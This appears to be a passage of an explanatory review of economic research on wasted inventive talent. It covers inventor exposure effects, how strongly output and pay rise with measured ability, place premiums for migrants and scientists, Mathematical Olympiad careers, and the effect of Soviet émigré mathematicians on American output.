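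The results are evidence against barriers that only restrict entry and don't affect people who get past them, but other kinds of barrier remain possible. In the full model of Hsieh and colleagues, a barrier to training also leaves those who get past it with less training, which cancels out their greater talent. Bell and colleagues accept that obstacles that also make people less productive at work could explain the pattern. They note that inventors from the disadvantaged groups earn less than others with similar citations, which suggests discrimination on the job.

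### Four times as many inventors

The estimate that the United States could have four times as many inventors comes from a simple calculation. Bell and colleagues took the rate of invention among men from the richest fifth of families and applied it to everybody, which gave 4.04 times the actual number of inventors. They used all men in that group, who are mostly white, because tax records don't show race.

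Bell and colleagues show that the fourfold gap exists, but they don't show that exposure could close it. The gap reflects every difference between the groups, including differences in early test scores, whatever their cause. The measured effects of exposure are far smaller. Moving from a city like New Orleans to one like Austin raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. Giving girls as much exposure to female inventors as boys have to male inventors would increase the total number of inventors by about 30 percent, since women are less than a fifth of inventors now.

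Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. Many inventions are never patented, and many patents are worth little. The median inventor in the data applied for one patent and received one citation. The gap between rich and poor is about as wide for highly cited patents, so low-value patents don't explain it. A harder problem is that patenting depends partly on who gets a job in a laboratory. People at companies with more than 100 employees file 70 percent of patents. If growing up among amplifier engineers mainly helps someone get a job at an amplifier company, another applicant loses that job, and the company may invent about as much as before. Bell and colleagues list such networks among the ways exposure might work, but their data can't separate the effect of networks from that of role models or early learning.

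Quadrupling the number of inventors would quadruple useful invention only if the new inventors were as able as today's and found as much worth inventing. Bell and colleagues assume both in their model, which treats exposure as unrelated to ability and holds the reward for inventing fixed however many people become inventors. They acknowledge that so large an increase might lower the value of each inventor's work, and its effect on economic growth is a further question.

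### Competing for the same places

*Does the Cream Always Rise to the Top?* (Celik, 2023) assumes that the number of places for inventors is fixed. Celik had no data on inventors' parents, so he matched people who patented between 1976 and 2006 to the average income and education of people with the same surname in the 1930 census. Surnames with higher average incomes in 1930 produced more inventors, but surnames with more education did not. Among inventors, however, a surname's average education predicted who was more prolific, and its average income did not.

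Celik concludes that the system picks the wrong people. In his model, young people compete for scarce training places on a score:

score = (1 − ν) × ability and schooling + ν × spending on credentials + luck

Spending on credentials improves a person's rank without making them a better inventor, so rich families can buy places for mediocre children. This could also explain why, even among rich families, children from the richer ones are more likely to become inventors, since families competing for rank never reach a point where they have spent enough.

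When Celik sets ν to zero, so that money no longer buys rank, and keeps the number of places fixed, the average inborn ability of those who get places rises by 23 percent and annual growth rises from 2.00 to 2.21 percent. The size of this gain deserves some caution because Celik can't observe inborn ability and has to infer it from the model, and because the places stand for the 11.6 percent of Americans with graduate degrees, a far larger group than inventors.

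The two models rest on different assumptions about what limits invention, and neither paper tests its assumption. In Bell and colleagues' model, each new inventor adds to the total without displacing anyone, so able people are the scarce input. In Celik's, each person who becomes an inventor displaces someone else, so finding more able children would make inventors more able on average without increasing their number. If training places or laboratory jobs are hard to expand, much of the fourfold increase would be impossible until someone paid for more of them.

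Governments often subsidise companies' research, which raises the demand for researchers. If there are no more researchers to hire, the subsidy may only raise the pay of existing ones, a concern that Bell and colleagues take from the economist Paul Romer. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) use a growth model and Danish data on who gets a PhD and who becomes an inventor. They find that research subsidies work better alongside subsidies for higher education, which let talented young people from poor families go into research. They also find that the two policies take different amounts of time to work, and that education policy is more effective in countries with greater income inequality.

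Subsidies of either kind do little for a child who never thinks of inventing. Bell and colleagues suggest mentoring by inventors and internships at local companies for children from under-represented groups who are very good at maths. Girls would be matched with female inventors. They don't know which programmes would work, and testing one directly would be slow and expensive because inventors are rare. If two children in a thousand would become inventors anyway, and a programme raised that by 37 percent, a trial would need roughly 70,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The patents would take some twenty years to appear. A trial limited to the best maths students could be smaller. Otherwise researchers have to measure something that happens sooner, such as which subjects the children later study, and hope that it predicts who will invent.

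## How far output rises with individual ability

Bringing lost inventors into research raises output only to the extent that able people produce more than others would in the same positions. Tyler Cowen thinks the difference is small. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he calls the rise of wages with IQ "quite modest" and infers that more IQ in the economy would not raise productivity dramatically. This follows only if wages reflect what workers add to output and the pattern among today's workers continues with abler ones.

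Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, instead sees a severe shortage of high-IQ workers. Psychologists scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. In the blog's *The Extreme Shortage of High IQ Workers* (2023), Tabarrok calculates that about 3.7 million of the 164 million American workers score above 130. Only 164,000 reach an IQ of about 146, the one-in-a-thousand level that he thinks the hardest chip-making jobs require. Mathematics, physics, business and the armed forces need the same people. Some of them would rather study philosophy, some are lazy, and poverty, discrimination or bad luck leaves others in jobs far below their potential. Tabarrok guesses that the country might get 100,000 of them into suitable jobs.

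The calculation shows that very high scorers are rare, which is true by the definition of the scale, but not how much worse a chip factory would run without them. If one-in-a-hundred engineers are nearly as good as one-in-a-thousand engineers, the pool is ten times as large and most of the shortage disappears. Cowen and Tabarrok therefore disagree about how steeply output rises with ability, especially near the top.

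### What employers pay for a higher score

Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2013), in *Returns to skills around the world*, compared wages with scores on the OECD's survey of adult skills. On average, prime-age workers who score one standard deviation higher in numeracy earn 18 percent more. The difference is 28 percent in the United States and between 12 and 15 percent in the Nordic countries. If the American figure compounds, an American who scores two standard deviations above the average in numeracy, ahead of about 98 percent of people, earns 64 percent more than the average worker.

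If a whole workforce became one standard deviation more able and output rose in line with pay, the 18 percent gain would equal about eight years of growth at 2 percent. The survey can't show whether output would rise that much, because it compares individuals while everyone else stays the same. The gain could be smaller if the abler workers ran short of equipment, or larger if they made each other more productive.

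Wages also reflect how a country sets pay. Hanushek and colleagues found that higher skills raise wages less in countries where more workers belong to unions, employment protection is stricter and the public sector is larger. An able Dane may well add as much output as an able American but work under a flatter pay scale. The comparisons also don't hold surroundings constant. Abler people tend to have had more schooling and to work for better firms, so part of the 18 percent may be due to the school or the firm.

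### The best-paid men in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at conscription with their later pay. Scores rose clearly with pay over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

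Ability beyond this level may still raise income. The Swedish result gives the average ability of people with a certain income, but Cowen's argument depends on the average income of people with a certain ability, which can follow a different pattern. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability raises pay by 20 percent, and that one person in a hundred, whatever their ability, has a stroke of luck that multiplies their pay by ten. The top 1 percent of earners are then the lucky ones, and their average ability is the same as everybody else's, even though ability still raises pay by 20 percent per standard deviation at every level. When it announced the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed to luck and social background as likely reasons for the plateau.

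The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison for Finnish conscripts, using their average earnings from age 35 to 45. The two countries' curves look very similar until about the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish one gets steeper. The average test rank was around the 60th percentile for Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for those at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1 percent. When Terviö instead compared average earnings at each level of ability, earnings rose with ability throughout, and fastest near the top.

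Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same steepening in Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, the top 1 percent of earners score on average one standard deviation above median earners, or ahead of roughly five men in six. Most of them are therefore far from Tabarrok's one in a thousand. Some men with high scores earn very little, while men with the lowest scores hardly ever reach the top, so a reasonably high score looks more like a requirement for high pay than a guarantee of it. Cowen posted the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) and recalled his earlier claim with Daniel Gross that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart, which is stronger than the abstract supports.

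Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income in different places, which would matter most for the rich. Future top earners in Sweden may also have made less effort on the test, which men there take before anyone decides whether they will serve. Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedish pay figures come from too early in men's careers. It finds that scores keep rising with pay in the twentieth year of work. But Terviö describes the Swedish study as covering ages 35 to 45, the same as the Finnish one, and if so, age can't explain much. Sweden is the only one of the three countries with a plateau, so the plateau is weak evidence that ability stops mattering.

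### Brothers and patents

Patents measure one kind of output more directly than pay does, and Finnish records make it possible to compare brothers. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked European patents to income, family and conscription records for about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984. About 1.3 percent of the men had become inventors. Aghion and colleagues measured ability with a visuospatial test, in which conscripts complete a pattern with a missing piece. They chose it because schooling seems to affect visuospatial scores less than verbal and arithmetic scores.

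Men in the top 5 percent on this test were 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than men a little below the middle, after allowing for their parents' income, education and occupations. Having a father in the top 5 percent of incomes rather than the bottom fifth added only 0.7 points.

Parents could still differ in ways the records miss, such as how they raise their children, but brothers born at most three years apart share most of this. When Aghion and colleagues compared brothers within the same family among 82,000 such men, a top score added 3.2 points, almost as much as before. The result holds for brothers born within a year of each other, but not for brothers born in the same year, among whom there are very few inventors. The abler brother may still have gone to a better university and found a better laboratory, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability in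 identical surroundings.

High ability and a rich family also strengthen each other's effect on invention. A rich father raises the chance of inventing by 0.6 percentage points for men outside the top 5 percent on the test and by 2.1 points for men within it. Aghion and colleagues see this as a sign of wasted talent, since the men who would gain most from a rich family usually don't have one. The difference seems to work through education, because it fades once the analysis allows for a science degree mattering more for high scorers.

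*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) shows that surroundings have a large effect of their own. The estimate relies on the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university, which shrank for many people when Finland opened new universities. In families where that distance determined whether a parent got a master's degree, the degree raised a child's chance of inventing by about 3.3 percentage points. The average chance in this larger sample, which included women, was 0.7 percent. The effect weakened after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s.

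### Sixty-six percent of what?

People often quote a different number from the Finnish research. Aghion and colleagues (2017) calculated how much each group of characteristics helps explain who becomes an inventor, a doctor or a lawyer. In the last column of their table, they added each man's own education to the model for inventors.

| Share of explained variation (%) | Inventors | Doctors | Lawyers | Inventors, with own education |
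|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 66 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Own education | – | – | – | 97 |
| Parents' education | 16 | 40 | 53 | 0.5 |
| Parents' income | 2 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Parents' occupational status | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Age, region, language and similar | 15 | 42 | 26 | 0.6 |

These are shares of the variation in who invents that the model explains. The model explains only 1.7 percent of the total variation when it leaves out a man's own education. The explained share is usually low for rare events, even when a factor has a large effect. If one man in twenty had a 5 percent chance of inventing and everyone else had a 1 percent chance, knowing each man's group would explain just 0.6 percent of the variation. High ability makes invention much more likely, though more than nine in ten of the highest scorers never patent anything. Terviö notes that about 7 percent of Finns with the highest visuospatial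 score are inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

The figure falls from 66 to 2 percent because the calculation counts only what each characteristic explains once all the others are in the model, and leaves out whatever two characteristics explain equally well. Suppose a high score gets a man into an engineering degree and only engineers invent. The score explains everything that can be explained until the degree is added to the model. It then explains nothing, because it makes no further difference among engineers, even though its effect on invention hasn't changed.

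An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), attributed 81.7 percent of the explained variation to a man's own education and 16.8 percent to his IQ. It also found that IQ accounts for 52.2 percent of the explained variation in how much education men get, so part of education's share reflects the effect of ability on schooling. The last column of the table also includes education, but it puts IQ's share at 2 percent. The draft used a sample about twice as large and included parents' wealth. The gap between the two estimates suggests that none of these shares is very reliable on its own.

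The changes in probability are more useful. Without controlling for education, a top score adds the 3.5 percentage points given above, which includes any effect of ability on the schooling a man chooses. Among men with the same kind of degree, a top score adds 1.6 points, nearly half as much. A science master's degree adds 10 points and a science PhD adds 22, although men who choose these degrees probably also differ from others in interests and ambition.

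The table shows only who enters an occupation, so cleverer doctors may still be better at treating patients even though IQ has a low share. Aghion and colleagues predict that if every man scored in the top tenth, Finland would have nearly three times as many inventors, 86 percent more doctors and no increase in lawyers. Reaching those numbers would also require more places at Finnish medical schools, where entry is competitive, and more laboratory jobs for inventors.

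### Thirteen-year-olds who took the SAT

The Finnish test groups together everyone in the top 5 percent, so it can't show whether differences in ability still matter within that group. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. The study gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to gifted children of about twelve or thirteen. Children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age get widely different scores on one designed for seventeen-year-olds.

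In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. All of them had been in the top 1 percent for their age. Among participants with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those who had scored higher in maths as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

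This supports Tabarrok better than his own calculation does, because it finds differences in output among people whom an ordinary test would treat as equals. It also counts against the idea that ability stops mattering at one standard deviation. But two people with doctorates may have had very different supervisors and equipment, and the highest scorers probably had first choice of both. Counting people with at least one patent or publication also doesn't show how much more the best of them produced, which an employer short of top engineers would want to know.

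### What the inventor doesn't keep

Cowen's argument also assumes that the private return to work is close to its social return. That is roughly true of a plumber but much less true of an inventor, because others can copy or build on an invention and competition soon lowers its price.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that consumers got nearly all the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the share that went to the companies that produced the technology at about 2.2 percent. Companies keep about 7 percent of the gains at first, but lose that share over time.

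Suppose one engineer's improvement is worth $1 million to society and an abler engineer's is worth $2 million. If the employer captures 2.2 percent of that value, the first improvement earns it $22,000 and the second $44,000. The employer would then pay at most $22,000 more for the abler engineer, whose improvement is worth $1 million more to society. So pay can rise only modestly with ability even when inventors' contributions rise very steeply.

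The inventor gets only part of the company's share. In the 2016 Finnish draft, each patent application raised an inventor's annual pay by 0.5 to 1.9 percent over the following decade. Owners who worked in the same firm gained 3.9 to 6.3 percent a year in the second half of that decade.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over all technological progress, including ideas that American companies took from universities or from abroad, so multiplying an inventor's salary by 45 would not give that inventor's contribution. Unlike inventors, people in rent-seeking work are paid more than they add. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance surged though its workers became no more talented, and concluded that these workers were capturing rising rents.

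These errors don't simply cancel out. Researchers are too few to have much effect on the average relationship between wages and IQ, but much of long-run growth depends on their ideas. Cowen's wage evidence is reasonable for most jobs but provides very little information about research, where the Finnish and American studies suggest ability matters most.

### Where the scale runs out

All this evidence concerns differences between people. The top group in the Finnish study starts at an IQ of about 125. The American children and the mathematics olympiad contestants in *Invisible Geniuses* represent higher levels of ability, but schools and employers already know how to use people across this whole range.

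IQ can't describe ability far beyond the human range, because the scale ranks people against each other. Among eight billion people, the highest-ranking person would have an IQ of about 195, and a score of 300 would have no meaning. Extending the wage figures to ten standard deviations above average, which is beyond any human, gives pay of about 5 times the average at 18 percent per standard deviation and about 12 times at the American figure of 28 percent. Neither result is a forecast, because the Nordic studies have conflicting results on whether the curve bends up or down even among the top tenth of earners.

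Employers also design jobs around the people they can hire. A company that needs a chip designed splits the work into parts that individual engineers can manage, and pays them for those parts. Nobody earns a wage for solving a problem that no human can solve, so wage data contain no information about what a solution would be worth.

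## The same ability in different countries

Economists can measure what surroundings contribute by comparing people of equal ability in different countries. For example, they could follow two eighteen-year-olds with the same score on the same hard test, one in a poor country and one in a rich country, and compare what they produce over the next twenty years. If the score captures everything about them that matters for the work, the gap in their output is due to their surroundings.

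People with the same score may still differ in how long they trained or which careers they want. Studies of migrants also have to account for selection, because people who move abroad may be more talented or ambitious than those who stay, and might have produced more even at home.

### Mathematicians at eighteen

Every contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad gets the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. Each country can send up to six people under twenty. For *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

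Ability matters even in this group. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a maths doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the harder problems were better predictors than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists who earned a maths doctorate were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That multiple is based on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2 percent) won a Fields Medal.

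Contestants with the same score also had very different careers depending on their country. The table compares contestants from high-income countries, who made up about half of the total, with those from other countries.

| Income of home country | Share of contestants | Chance of a maths doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | −15 points | −34% | −56% |
| Lower middle | 23% | −10 points | −19% | −32% |
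| Upper middle | 18% | −4 points | −8% | −17% |

The percentages for publications and citations are approximate because Agarwal and Gaulé added one to everybody's count before taking logarithms, to include people who had published nothing. With many zeros in the data, the result is not quite a percentage of total output, and the true gap could be larger. The doctorate figures are easier to interpret. About 26 percent of contestants from high-income countries earned a doctorate, which implies about 11 percent for equally strong contestants from low-income countries.

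Both sides of the argument about cognition can cite this study. By its estimates, coming from a low-income country reduces a contestant's publications by about as much as scoring 12 points lower. The standard deviation of the scores is 11 points, so country and ability matter about equally here. Those who think ability is scarce can point out that small differences among the world's best teenagers still predict who will advance mathematics decades later, while those who think surroundings are the constraint can reply that coming from a poor country cancels the advantage of an extra standard deviation of talent.

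Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that the total loss is modest. If contestants from poorer countries had done as well as contestants from rich countries with the same scores, the whole group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations. Low-income countries account for less than 4 of those 10 percentage points because they sent so few contestants.

Agarwal and Gaulé treat their estimate of the effect of coming from a poor country as a lower bound, because anyone who reaches the Olympiad has already overcome many obstacles. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. A gifted child who never hears of the competition doesn't appear in the data. But the calculation assumes that additional mathematicians would not take jobs from existing ones,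 and some Soviet mathematicians did so when they came to the United States.

The gap may also reflect differences between the contestants. Those from low-income countries scored about 3 points higher on average, perhaps because they had more to gain from doing well. If they trained harder for the test, their scores may overstate their ability. Some may have cared less about mathematics than about getting into a good university. Agarwal and Gaulé reply that rich countries probably have better training camps, which would inflate scores there instead.

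### The same worker on two sides of a border

For ordinary workers, the effect of place shows up in wages. *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) used records on about two million workers in the United States and 42 developing countries from around 2000. It concentrated on men in their late thirties with 9 to 12 years of schooling, all of it in their home country. In the United States, people with this much schooling commonly work as drivers, cleaners and labourers.

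Immigrants in the United States earned on average 6.8 times as much as men of the same age and schooling who had stayed in their home countries, after adjusting for the cost of living. The average gives more weight to countries with more working-age people.

Migrants may also be abler or more driven in ways that the records don't show. To allow for this, Clemens and colleagues looked at how much the wage gap shrank when they accounted for age, schooling and sex, and assumed that unrecorded differences matter just as much. Suppose that immigrants earn 6 times as much before these adjustments and 5 times as much after them, a fall of one sixth. In the simplest version of the method, unrecorded differences take off another sixth, which leaves a ratio of about 4.2. (The full version also takes into account how well the recorded traits explain wages.)

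This lowers the average ratio to 5.65 and reduces the gain from moving, which is still at least $13,700 a year. Clemens and colleagues call this gap in pay between identical workers the place premium. It ranges from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen, though they advise caution about ratios well above 10.

Selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the median country, unrecorded differences between migrants and those who stayed would have to matter about twelve times as much as recorded ones to explain all of it. Clemens and colleagues found eleven comparisons that used people's earnings before they migrated. In some, migrants had unrecorded advantages, but these never mattered more than the recorded ones.

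A cleaner who moves to a richer country may earn five times as much without becoming five times better at cleaning. The new employer may have better equipment and management, but the customers are also richer and can pay more for a clean office. The place premium therefore includes the value of having rich customers, as well as anything that helps people get more done. It applies to one additional migrant, and would probably shrink if hundreds of millions of people moved. The result is strong evidence that surroundings matter for routine work, but it provides little evidence about research.

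### Scientists whose visas sent them home

A visa rule lets researchers study scientists who had less choice about where to live. Foreign students who come to the United States on a Fulbright fellowship, funded mainly by the American government, must usually spend two years in their home country before they can return on a work visa. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) used this rule to compare scientists who had to leave with others who could stay.

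In a 2008 draft under the same title, Kahn and MacGarvie matched 223 Fulbright fellows with 223 other foreign students who had earned doctorates in the same department at about the same time, with the same supervisor where possible. After their doctorates, the fellows spent 78 percent of their years outside the United States, compared with 33 percent for the others. Both groups had American research training, so the comparison mostly captures the effect of their surroundings afterward.

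The effect depends on how rich the home country is. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) used a larger sample of 249 pairs. It estimated that fellows from a country at the 25th percentile of income published about 40 percent fewer papers than the comparison group. The gap was 29 percent at the median and close to zero at the 90th percentile. For fellows from the poorer countries, the gap was largest, at 56 percent, on papers that listed them as the last author, who is often the head of the laboratory. These figures probably understate the effect of living in a poorer country, because some fellows stayed in the United States and some scientists in the comparison group left.

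The two groups still differed. Almost half of the fellows came from Latin America and only 7 from Asia, while 82 of the other students were Asian. Kahn and MacGarvie allowed for income in the home country and for papers published before graduation. But committees in each country help choose the fellows, and may have preferred applicants who wanted to work on local problems over those most likely to publish abroad.

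Publication counts also miss some of what the returning scientists contributed. Authors in the poorer home countries cited the fellows' papers more than three times as often as the comparison group's papers, while American authors cited them 36 percent less often. This is still the best evidence here that place affects scientists' output, because a rule set before they graduated largely determined where they lived. The rule made no measurable difference to the output of scientists from rich countries, so the United States isn't the only place with good conditions for research.

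### People who chose to move

The gaps are much larger in comparisons of people who chose whether to move. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied about 2,200 Olympiad medallists, comparing those with the same score, year and home country. Medallists who had moved to the United States produced about five times as many publications, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home. Those who had moved elsewhere produced about three times as many.

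Moving probably didn't cause all of this difference. Agarwal and colleagues used where people lived in 2016, and a mathematician who has already done excellent work is more likely to get an American job offer. They also found current jobs and locations for only 55 percent of the medallists, and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. People who have left research publish little and are harder to find online, so this assumption probably makes the stayers look less productive than they are.

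The study also estimates that if every contestant who wanted to study in the United States could do so, the share who moved there would rise from 15 to 41 percent, and the output of each new cohort would rise by 42 percent. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) later raised the estimated increase in output to as much as 50 percent. Both estimates assume that moving causes the whole difference in output between migrants and stayers. If moving accounted for only half of the difference in log output, it would multiply a medallist's output by 2.3 instead of five, and the 42 percent increase would shrink to about 19 percent.

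In a survey of 610 former contestants, 66 percent of those from developing countries said they would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25 percent did. Money seems to be the main obstacle. Given a hypothetical choice between a better university without funding and a lower-ranked one with it, 81 percent of contestants from developing countries chose the lower-ranked one.

*The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) removes some of the selection by following the same inventors before and after they moved between the European Union and the United States. Their patent applications rose by 33 percent a year compared with those of similar inventors who stayed. *Global Mobile Inventors* (Bahar, Choudhury and colleagues) reports a far larger raw gap worldwide, with inventors who move two to three times as productive as those who don't. Much of the raw gap may therefore exist before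 anyone moves, though moving between two rich regions also changes an inventor's surroundings less than moving from a poor country to a rich one.

Even the 33 percent isn't what a randomly chosen inventor would gain, because people may move when they have a promising project or when a foreign company suits them unusually well. Prato interprets the increase as a sign that inventors go where they are more productive. In her growth model, ending migration between the two regions would lower annual growth in both by about 0.07 percentage points.

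### Equipment, colleagues or a different career

A scientist who moves to a richer country usually gets several advantages at once. Kahn and MacGarvie list better collaborators and laboratories, less teaching, easier access to journal editors, and more jobs that allow basic research. None of these studies can measure each advantage separately, but some of their results narrow down which ones matter.

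Equipment can't fully explain the gap between countries, because the gap is also large in mathematics, which requires very little equipment. Colleagues probably matter too. Prato found that when an inventor emigrated, collaborators who stayed behind increased their patent applications by 16 percent a year. Their own country hadn't changed, so they most likely learned from the colleague who had moved. But a successful joint project could also have led to both the new patents and the job offer abroad.

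Career choice seems to explain most of the publication gap between Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries. Contestants from low-income countries were 58 percent less likely to earn a maths doctorate than those from rich countries with the same scores, and were 63 percent lower on the publication measure in *Invisible Geniuses*. If people with doctorates published the same amount wherever they came from, the gap in doctorates alone would account for about nine-tenths of the publication gap.

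The gap between migrants and stayers has a different explanation. According to the 2023 study of medallists, it exists mostly because academics in the United States produce more than academics who stayed at home, and less because migrants are more likely to become academics. The two findings are compatible because growing up in a poor country can keep a talented person out of mathematics, and working there can hold back someone who became a mathematician anyway. Contestants from poor countries who earn doctorates may also earn them abroad, and so no longer work in the conditions that would hold them back.

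When a talented contestant doesn't become a mathematician, whether that is a loss depends on what they do instead. An earlier draft of *Invisible Geniuses*, quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, found that contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to earn doctorates in other subjects, but not by nearly enough to make up for the shortfall in mathematics doctorates. The published version found that medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than others to work in other academic fields, and it found no clear increase in industry jobs. However, Agarwal and Gaulé couldn't trace everyone, and they accept that some may have done valuable work elsewhere. A contestant who chose engineering because it paid better has misallocated their talent only if they would have contributed more as a mathematician.

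### Finding and training the young

Ability at eighteen depends partly on where a person grows up. *The Talent Equation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2025) defines talent as the capacity to solve new problems in the late teenage years, whether innate or learned. By then, countries already differ enormously. Africa has produced three Olympiad gold medallists, and Romania 86. India rose from 52nd at the Olympiad in 2017 to fourth in 2024. Inborn ability can't change that much in seven years, so India must have become better at finding or preparing its contestants. Comparing people with equal scores leaves out this earlier effect of place.

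Agarwal and Gaulé think targeted support for gifted teenagers would be worthwhile, and have set up a fund that supports organisations in more than 30 countries. They also admit that no one knows much about which kinds of support work. Standard tests can miss unconventional thinkers, and many children in remote areas never take them. No solid evidence yet shows whether AI tools can spot hidden talent in students' work, or whether special schools, distance learning or short intensive courses do most for students' later careers.

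Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, tested one form of training in a randomised trial, which largely avoids the problem of selection. National Olympiad organisations nominated 620 gifted students from 44 countries. One group got a place on an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, while the comparison group got equivalent materials to study alone. The trial therefore measured what teaching adds for students who already have access to the material.

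Students offered a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher in the final exam, a small gain, but about half of them had barely taken part. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate a gain of 0.66 standard deviations for students who took part fully, assuming that the offer helped only through participation. The information they had about students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the variation in participation, so choosing more carefully whom to invite would not have helped much. The exam covered the material taught in the course, and no one will know for many years whether these students do more mathematics as adults.

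## What happens when brains, equipment or access change alone

Scientists who migrate change colleagues, equipment and jobs at once, but historical events have sometimes changed one part of scientists' working conditions and left the rest roughly the same. Governments have expelled scientists without touching their laboratories, bombs have wrecked university buildings whose staff survived, and wars have cut off researchers who kept their jobs from foreign work.

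Economists call such events natural experiments. A useful one surprises researchers, so they can't have prepared for it, and affects some of them much more than others. Economists can then use the less affected researchers to estimate what would have happened to the rest without the event.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied how their arrival affected the American mathematicians already there. Between 1992 and 2008, the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans.

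Soviet mathematics had developed in near isolation since the 1930s. Mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad, and the authorities opened their letters. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. After 1992, an American who worked on integral equations suddenly had talented émigré colleagues, who were also rivals, while an American statistician had hardly any. Émigrés came to write about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States in the ten most Soviet fields, but their share stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American fields.

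Borjas and Doran scored 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their mix of fields before 1990 matched the Soviet mix, then compared how the output of those with high and low scores changed after 1992. An American whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly later published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in that period.

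The one-third figure describes an extreme case, because hardly anyone matched the pattern perfectly. Avner Friedman, the closest match among the ten most prolific Americans, had a correlation of 0.63 with it. More typically, the quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet work published 21 percent fewer papers in the 1990s than their earlier careers had led Borjas and Doran to predict.

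They also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Among the most exposed quarter, the expected number in the top tenth by citations fell by nearly a fifth. For those who wrote papers with an émigré, the number neither fell nor rose. These coauthors may have been unusually good mathematicians to begin with, since émigrés could choose whom to work with.

Young mathematicians suffered most. Among people with less than ten years' experience, those with a perfect match became about three times as likely as those with no match to stop publishing in any given year. For people with twenty years' experience or more, the difference was small and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

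### Did America get more mathematics?

These comparisons concern individuals, but the value of extra brains depends on how much they add to total output. To estimate this, Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers the established Americans would have published without the émigrés, then compared that with the number the two groups actually published together.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
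|---|---|---|
| Predicted, without émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Actual, established Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Actual, émigrés | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total minus prediction | −236 | +284 |
| Standard error | 190 | 167 |

Either difference could be due to chance. Borjas and Doran conclude that the Americans' output shrank, the émigrés filled the gap, and there is no evidence that total output grew much.

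For the 1990s this seems right. If the émigrés' 371 papers had all been additional, the total would have exceeded the prediction by 371, which is well outside the margin of error. The evidence for the longer period is much weaker. The gain of 284 papers has a margin of error of about 330 either way, so there may have been no gain at all, or all 432 émigré papers may have been additional. Total citations rose by about 4 percent more than predicted, with an even wider margin of error.

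The quarter of American mathematicians whose work least resembled Soviet work should have been almost unaffected, yet in the 1990s they published 39 percent more papers than predicted. Either the method is imprecise, or some resources moved towards fields with less competition. The totals also leave out everyone who started publishing after 1989, including anyone the Soviet ideas drew into mathematics.

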